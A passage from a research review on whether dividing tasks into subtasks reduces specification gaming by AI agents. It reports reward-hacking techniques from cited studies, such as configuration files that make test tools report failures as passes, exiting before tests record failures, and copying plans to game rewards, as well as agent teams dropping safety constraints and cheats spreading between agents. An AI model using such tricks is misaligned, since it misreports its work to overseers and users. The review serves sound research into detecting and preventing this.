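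Intent doesn't matter under Krakovna's definition, so the SQL database still counts as specification gaming, but so does every bug that the visible tests miss. The difference between exploiting tests and being unable to design a large program matters in practice, because the first problem calls for tests that are harder to exploit, while the second may call for an easier task or more help.

Some of the evidence points to inability. Weaker models had larger gaps, although their visible scores were about the same as those of stronger models. The compiler built under human supervision is the clearest case. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it with a standard collection of over 900 C programs as its tests, and nobody optimised it for SpecBench. It could hardly have gamed visible tests that played no part in its development. Its gap came almost entirely from accepting invalid programs, such as one with a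 "break" command outside a loop, because its own tests contained only valid ones. (Its hidden score is also flattering, since 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from the collection it was built to pass. On the rest, it passed about two thirds.)

The SQL result is tentative evidence for the opposite. The agent's written specification already stated that users would combine features, yet the gap shrank only when combinations appeared in the visible tests. This suggests that the agent could have done more but worked towards the tests instead. The gap therefore reflects a mix of gaming, inability and omissions in the tests. A small gap doesn't mean the program is good, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

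The visible tests in SpecBench work like completion checks on subtasks. The results show that passing them is weak evidence that a large program works as a whole. They don't show that dividing the work made the programs worse, because no agent worked with only whole-program tests.

### When different agents build the parts

When several agents divide up a job, there can be none looking at the whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. Based on the transcripts, Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to task decomposition. When a manager splits up the job, constraints not written into a subtask tend to disappear. On one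 task, agents had to build a news recommender from data that included misinformation. Single agents mostly added fixed rules to filter out suspicious articles, while teams almost always left such rules out.

Reading transcripts can suggest a cause but not establish it. The difference also depended on the model. It nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent difference with OpenAI's models.

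#### Who checks the whole system

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested causes and remedies more directly. In their main task, agents build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so even a classifier that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost

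$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445$$

dollars per patient. The agents have to sacrifice one goal or compromise on both. A team that saves money by missing sepsis cases isn't clearly gaming the specification, because low cost was a stated goal too. But catching sepsis is a property of the whole classifier, so the task shows what can happen to such a property when agents divide the work.

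In each team, a manager split the job into eight subtasks and gave each one to a separate coder, and the coders couldn't message one another. For comparison, a single agent using the same Claude model did the whole job. The share of sepsis cases caught was lower for teams than for single agents, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. The difference was about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and about 5 with Opus 4.1. On a second task, the news recommender, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest difference in safety score, at 3 points, and the other four models had differences of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability or from the same team's results on another task.

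Srinivasan and colleagues then had the manager in some teams start by writing safety requirements for the whole system. In others, they made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. The table gives the estimated gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
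|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Neither the group chat's gain on sepsis nor the safety lead's gain on the recommender was statistically significant. Combining the document with the safety lead was the most reliable remedy. Agent review of each piece of work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer could only approve a coder's subtask or send it back, whereas the safety lead could repair a fault wherever it arose.

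Srinivasan and colleagues propose *diffusion of responsibility* as the explanation, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the complete classifier on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, although each team had nine agents that could have done them.

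They then checked whether these three behaviours could account for the difference in safety. When they included the behaviours in a regression, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9, a reduction of 84%. On the recommender it shrank from 12.4 to 10.4, a 16% reduction that was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis result but a weak one for the recommender result. Even the 84% isn't a causal estimate, because the researchers chose each team's arrangement but only observed what its agents did.

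The comparison also changes two things at once, because the teams divided the work and had more agents. A single agent working through the same eight subtasks would have shown which change mattered, but the study didn't include one.

### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Agents that build on each other's work can also pass on ways to cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They first trained the models on synthetic documents about the testing environment, then used reinforcement learning on programming problems whose tests could be tricked. Qwen mostly learned to add a configuration file that makes the testing tool report failures as passes. Gemma mostly learned to end the program before the tests could record a failure. Hu and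 colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter grader.

They then gave code from these models to other models without this training, as examples to consult while solving different problems. After seeing ten of Qwen's submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its own, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Gemma's trick spread less, to at most 19.1% with ten examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a configuration file looks like an ordinary part of testing, while a command to quit has no obvious place in a solution. GPT-5.5 hacked more often when it could revise failed code after seeing the test errors, doing so in 24.9% of those cases.

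#### Plans that contain the shortcut

Plans can also pass these tricks from one model to another. In another experiment, the trained Qwen model wrote a plan and a coder without that training carried it out, with several attempts and feedback from the tests. As the coder, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a hack on 20.2% of problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12.9% and Claude Opus 5 on 2.9%. With a planner that hadn't learned to hack, no coder exceeded 0.6%. Forcing the coder to follow the plan would make this worse, because the shortcut is one of the planned steps.

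#### Whether a shortcut dies out

A long job may pass through many agents, and a shortcut can become rarer or more common along the way. Hu and colleagues derive a condition for this. Let $x_t$ be the share of hacks among the passing submissions after $t$ hand-overs, and suppose each agent sees $k$ of them. If hacks are rare, the agent sees exactly one with a probability of about $kx_t$, and then produces a hack with probability $\theta_1$. Without any hacked examples, it passes with probability $u_0$. The share of hacks at the next hand-over is therefore about

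$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\,x_t.$$

Suppose an agent sees five submissions, one of which is a hack, and copies the hack 5% of the time. If the agent can solve half the problems honestly, the share of hacks halves at each hand-over. If it can solve only a tenth, the share grows to two and a half times its size. Hu and colleagues saw the share of hacks grow on hard problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose code also gained more persuasive comments justifying the hack. Decomposition could help by making each part easy enough to solve honestly, but it also adds hand-overs, and the experiments didn't test the combined effect.

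When coders reviewed their own code, every one hacked less, but most still hacked sometimes. Separate reviewers stopped most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers let more hacks through if they knew the code had passed the tests. In a different setup, one agent combined four agents' solutions to the same problem, and hacks almost never survived if an honest agent's solution had also passed.

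#### Ordinary models copy too

The researchers in these experiments started with models they had trained in an environment that made cheating easy. Vaid studied ordinary released models whose instructions forbade cheating. Most of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat still cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing marked a submission as accepted. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the overall share reached only 12%.

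Models differed in how readily they copied cheats, but the pattern was not the same in both studies. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats more often than it cheated alone, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an older Claude model copied the most, and GPT-5.5 almost never copied on its first attempt. The studies used different models and different kinds of cheat, so neither supports a general ranking of developers.

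Cheating also depended on what one agent passed to the next. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat usually cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When Vaid instead gave the new problem to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes, the fresh agent cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessor had seen no cheat. Short notes may therefore be safer to hand over than a full record of earlier attempts, as long as they include the requirements for the whole job.

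## Experiments that compare agents with and without decomposition

A direct test of decomposition would give the same agent the same work, once as a whole and once in parts, and count how often it gamed the specification each way. The experiments so far have not done this. Thaman split every chain into steps, MONA and its control both used the same two steps, and Srinivasan and colleagues changed the number of agents along with the division of work. Many other studies compare agents with and without subtasks, but almost all measure only how well the agent does the task.

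### A claimed reduction of 34%

One paper, *The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025), reports that decomposition into 12 to 25 steps reduced reward hacking by 34%. Sahoo and Junkin built their model from small transformers in the style of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A planner module represents goals at several levels of detail, a coordinator passes them on, and four executors process the text. They trained the model on 1,000 samples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and tested it on another 50.

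The paper's title refers to "embodied AI systems", which usually means robots and other agents that act in a physical or simulated world. In the experiment, however, the model never acts in any environment, so there is no work it could pretend to have done.

Sahoo and Junkin use "reward hacking" as a label for activity inside the network. They count a layer as showing specification gaming if its average activation and average detection score both exceed thresholds they set by hand. The paper reports no check that flagged activity coincides with bad output. One of its plots measures hacking risk as 1 minus a "consistency score", but that score is 0.164 for every test sample, so the measure can't be used to distinguish samples.

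The curve is also odd because hacking peaked at 4 to 8 steps, so moderate decomposition looked worse than less decomposition. The paper doesn't state whether the 34% fall is measured from that peak or from an undivided task. If it is measured from the peak, the best decomposition might be no better than none. The configuration in the appendix lists decompositions into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, and only 16 is in the recommended range.

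Fifty test samples are too few to distinguish an effect of this size from chance. A fall from 15 hacked samples in 50 to 10 in 50 would be a reduction of a third, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. Sahoo and Junkin call the link correlational and say that the curve could reflect limits on the model's capacity. They plan to test at least 500 samples and to separate the effect of depth from that of the modules. For now, the 34% figure provides almost no evidence about long-horizon agents.

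### Rewards that can refer to subtasks

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, ran a much better experiment on a neighbouring question. They asked whether agents follow instructions about how to do a task more closely if the reward can refer to subtasks. A *flat* reward depends only on the state $s$ and the action $a$. Their *hierarchical* reward has two parts,

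$$r_L(s,o,a) \quad \text{and} \quad r_H(o^-,s,o).$$

The first rates an action given the current subtask $o$, which is an option in Sutton's sense. The second rates the choice of a subtask given the previous subtask, $o^-$.

The experiments used three simulated environments. In Rescue World, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and avoid hazardous areas while carrying them. In iTHOR, a simulated home, it had to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between them and keeping away from a stool when handling eggs. In Kitchen, it had to chop vegetables in a given order. For each environment, GPT-4o turned the instructions into 24 candidate rewards of each kind, and the agents trained on these together with a reward for finishing the task. A third group trained on the task reward alone.

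Qian and colleagues then scored every policy with hand-written rewards that encoded the instructions correctly. The table gives the share of policies that reached the highest possible total score.

| Environment | Task reward only | With flat reward | With hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Thirty people who watched videos of the agents in Rescue World or Kitchen mostly agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated agents with hierarchical rewards 4.47 for following the chopping order and agents with flat rewards 1.70. In Rescue World, the overall ratings were 4.64 and 3.46, but the ratings for avoiding hazards differed little.

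The table covers few policies. For the flat and hierarchical rewards, it counts only policies that completed the task, and the Rescue World percentages would match 1 of 8 and 9 of 13 policies. Still, the differences are large and in the same direction in all three environments.

Flat rewards failed for two reasons. First, an instruction such as "deliver a different type from last time" depends on the previous subtask, which a flat reward has no record of. A designer could fix this by adding the last delivered item to the state, as Ng and colleagues did with their numbered flags. Second, a flat reward could express the chopping order in Kitchen, but GPT-4o had to work out the order from coordinates and succeeded only once. Subtasks made a correct reward easier to write in Kitchen, though a current model might do better with the flat version.

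The stool instruction shows how a badly written reward leads to gaming. GPT-4o's flat rewards penalised the agent for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an object, so the agent didn't avoid the stool on the way. Its average score on this instruction was −35.2, compared with −23.4 for agents with no such penalty and −3.8 for those with hierarchical rewards.

But all three groups used the same two-level agent with the same subtasks, so the experiment measures the benefit of letting a reward refer to subtasks. It can't show the effect of having a designer divide a task into subtasks. Its scores also don't distinguish an agent that exploited its reward from one that never learned the instruction.

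### Planning scaffolds for language models

A *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that runs a language model as an agent by passing its commands to tools and returning the results. Many scaffolds now divide the task into subtasks, and their developers usually test them against a version that doesn't.

#### Task-Decoupled Planning

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, compared Task-Decoupled Planning with three other ways of running the same models, including ReAct, which reasons and acts one step at a time over a single growing history. In Task-Decoupled Planning, a supervisor model turns the task into a graph of subtasks and their dependencies. A planner and an executor then work on one subtask at a time and see only the information relevant to it. After every action, the supervisor marks the subtask as completed, failed or in need of more steps.

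These experiments report constraints met, answer accuracy, task reward and tokens used, but no exploit rate. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, decomposition barely changed accuracy. With DeepSeek-V3.2, ReAct answered 72% of questions correctly and Task-Decoupled Planning 73%. Counting only the questions each agent answered, accuracy was 73% for ReAct and 86% for Task-Decoupled Planning. These figures imply that ReAct gave a wrong answer to about 26% of all questions, while Task-Decoupled Planning gave a wrong answer to about 12% and left about 15% unanswered. A safeguard would ideally reduce wrong answers presented as finished work in this way, but a wrong answer is usually just a mistake, and some of the unanswered runs may have run out of steps.

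On TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning, the same agent delivered a plan in 97% of runs, but the plan met every constraint in fewer than 1% of runs. ReAct's plans did no better. Inability probably explains most of this gap too.

#### OneDayAgent

In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the closest existing design to a direct test. Their scaffold splits an everyday request, such as editing a slide deck from web research, into at most six subtasks. At the end, a verifier compares the finished product with the original request and sends defects back for repair. They switched decomposition and verification on and off independently, using the model GLM-5.2 on 104 tasks.

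| Scaffold | Score | Minutes per task | Tool calls | Tasks scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 9 |
| Decomposition | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 3 |
| Verification | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 5 |

Each feature alone raised the score by 3.3 points, but verification was much cheaper. Together they added 5 points, less than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests they fix some of the same failures. With only 104 tasks, differences this small could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

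An AI judge sets the score using a list of criteria for each task. An invented source would raise the score if the judge believed it, so the experiment can't show whether either feature reduced gaming. It does show how much a verifier can miss. With both features on, 101 of the 104 products eventually passed verification, but only 58 tasks got full marks, so the judge took points off at least 43 products that had passed.

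#### HIPIF

*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to decompose tasks. During training, the agent proposes a subgoal, acts on it, judges whether it is complete, and then replaces the detailed history of that subgoal with a short record. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the 3-billion-parameter version succeeded 96.1% of the time with subgoals and shortened histories, compared with 73.9% without them. The 7-billion-parameter version succeeded 99.2% of the time with them and 87.5% without.

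The comparison removes the subgoals and the shortened histories together, so either could explain the gain. Diao and colleagues also considered reward hacking when they designed the subtask rewards. These rewards only subtract points, for example when a subgoal mentions an object that isn't there or when the agent repeats an action with the same result. This choice is sensible because an agent can't gain points by collecting penalties, as the CoastRunners boat did by collecting targets. But they didn't measure whether it reduced hacking, and an agent could avoid some of the penalties by setting vague subgoals.

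#### Plans switched on and off

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of planning more cleanly by switching a persistent, editable plan on or off while keeping the rest of the scaffold fixed. It tested four models on two coding benchmarks. For weaker models, the plan kept runs going long enough to attempt a fix, which raised both success and cost. For stronger models, it changed success little and reduced cost, mainly because agents ran fewer tests after editing the code.

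Fan and colleagues call those tests redundant, and the stable success rates support that description. The study did not count exploits, so it does not show whether agents with a plan also skipped checks that mattered. It removed one possible shortcut by excluding web search, which could have led agents to the reference solutions. Liu and colleagues also included a condition with no plan, in which coding agents fell back on habits from training and fixed fewer bugs. Their study measured success and compliance, but not gaming.

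### Why higher success might mean less gaming

These results could still be indirectly relevant to specification gaming. If agents cheat mostly when honest attempts fail, as Thaman's results on harder tasks suggest, a scaffold that raises success should also reduce cheating.

A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose an agent's honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and an agent whose attempt is failing cheats with probability $q$. The exploit rate is then

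$$e = (1-p)\,q.$$

Raising $p$ from 0.70 to 0.85 halves the exploit rate. OneDayAgent's gains are smaller. If its scores were success probabilities, an increase from 0.771 to 0.821 would cut the exploit rate by about 22%, for instance from 6.5% to 5.1%.

Subtasks can also make honest work easier to learn. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compared tasks with the same rules that needed different numbers of actions. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make training unstable, while subgoals or larger actions stabilised it and improved results on Sudoku, the puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports better performance from a trained hierarchy of subtasks. Agents that learn honest solutions early may have less reason to find dishonest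 ones, though neither study tested this.

In the model, decomposition does not change $q$, but in practice it may. Decomposition raised OneDayAgent's tool calls by about 60%, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to find a shortcut. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* counted cases where an agent improved its score on public tests without improving on the real task. Their share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. Success rates are also poor evidence when an agent can fool the grader, because they then include successful cheating.

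### Plans that agents write for themselves

In most of these scaffolds, a language model both writes the subtasks and carries them out. If the agent in the customer pipeline plans its own cleaning step, it could write the subtask as "repair every broken record" or "leave no broken records in the table". The second is easier because the agent can satisfy it by deleting the records, and then truthfully report that the subtask is complete.

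*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) treats an agent's verdict on its own progress as a hackable proxy, and argues that more capable agents will optimise it more effectively. Scaffolds differ in how much they rely on such verdicts. OneDayAgent's verifier checks the product against the user's original request, so completing an easy subtask isn't enough to pass. In HIPIF, one model sets the subgoals and judges them, but during training the simulator decides whether the whole task succeeded, so easy subgoals earn no reward on their own. Task-Decoupled Planning has a revision stage that can rewrite or remove unfinished subtasks when the work isn't going as planned. This helps the agent recover from a bad plan, but it could also lower the standard the work has to meet.

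Training can make specification gaming worse if it rewards an agent for following its own plan. *Plan Before Search* (2026) rewarded a small model for how closely its reasoning matched the plan it had written. At around training step 90, the model began gaming the reward by copying the plan word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed. Requiring only a modest match, with a threshold of 0.25, prevented the collapse. The plan reward then added only about 0.02 to the average score on questions that needed several searches.

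### Exploit rates under other changes

No study from 2026 appears to have measured exploit rates with planning switched on and off. Researchers have measured how other changes to an agent's set-up affect these rates, so the methods for such a comparison exist.

The study of self-improving code agents tested "retrospection", in which the agent criticises its own work at random moments or after its score jumps. This cut hacking by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases on one benchmark and had no consistent effect on the other. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and classed 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered that rate by only 6.2 points. Each model ran in its own developer's scaffold or an open-source one, so the results don't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. *Towards Understanding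 Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) released eight settings in which models can score well by unintended means, five of them outside coding. Measures applied at run time reduced gaming in these settings but didn't eliminate it.

### The missing experiment

To settle the question, an experiment would need to use one model and one set of tasks, and vary decomposition and step verification independently, giving four groups of runs. Zheng and colleagues varied decomposition and final verification independently.

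Every agent should receive the same text, including a description of each subtask, so that extra wording can't explain a difference between groups. In the two groups with decomposition, software would release one subtask at a time. In the other two, the agent would get all the subtasks at once and could work in any order. The groups with step verification would use the same tests on the same intermediate files, with the same number of retries, whether or not the software enforced an order.

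Agents with and without decomposition also need access to the same shortcuts. If the agents with decomposition could open only the files for their current subtask, any drop in exploits might be due to the restricted access rather than the decomposition, since Thaman found that restricting access reduces exploits by itself.

The researchers would grade the whole product with hidden tests, like those Zhao and colleagues used in SpecBench, and apply fixed rules to the logs to record exploits, including failed ones. They could then tell whether decomposition replaced cheating with honest success or honest failure. They would also need some tasks with shortcuts that span several steps, because almost any enforced order would look effective if every exploit took only one command.

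#### How many runs it needs

Suppose the exploit rate without decomposition is 6.5%, as in Thaman's undefended runs, and decomposition halves it to 3.25%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

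Here this gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0608 + 0.0314)}{0.0325^2} \approx 690.$$

An experiment with 104 runs per group, like the OneDayAgent experiment, would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the same effect. Thaman ran each model on 40 single-step instances, for which the expected number of exploits is about three without decomposition and one with it.

The number depends heavily on how often agents cheat to begin with and on how much decomposition helps.

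| Exploit rate without decomposition | With decomposition | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 57.1% | 28.6% | 45 |
| 6.5% | 3.25% | 690 |
| 6.5% | 5.1% | 4,400 |
| 0.8% | 0.4% | 5,850 |

The first row uses the overall rate from *BAITBENCH*, and the last uses Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. A study with heavily baited tasks would therefore need fewer runs, but its result might not carry over to ordinary work. The third row uses the indirect effect calculated from OneDayAgent's scores. An experiment with 690 runs per group would probably not detect that effect.

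Four groups of 690 runs make 2,760 in total. If the effects of decomposition and verification don't depend on each other, about half as many would be enough, because every run then helps to estimate both effects. But verification may work much better on a decomposed task. Detecting a 3.25-point difference between verification's effect with and without decomposition would take about 1,370 runs per group, or nearly 5,500 in total. These figures also assume that runs are independent. Repeated runs on one task share its shortcuts, so running 20 tasks 35 times each would give a less precise estimate for tasks in general than running 700 different tasks once each.

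The cost isn't prohibitive. SpecBench used 2,046 runs on large programming projects and cost about $39,000.
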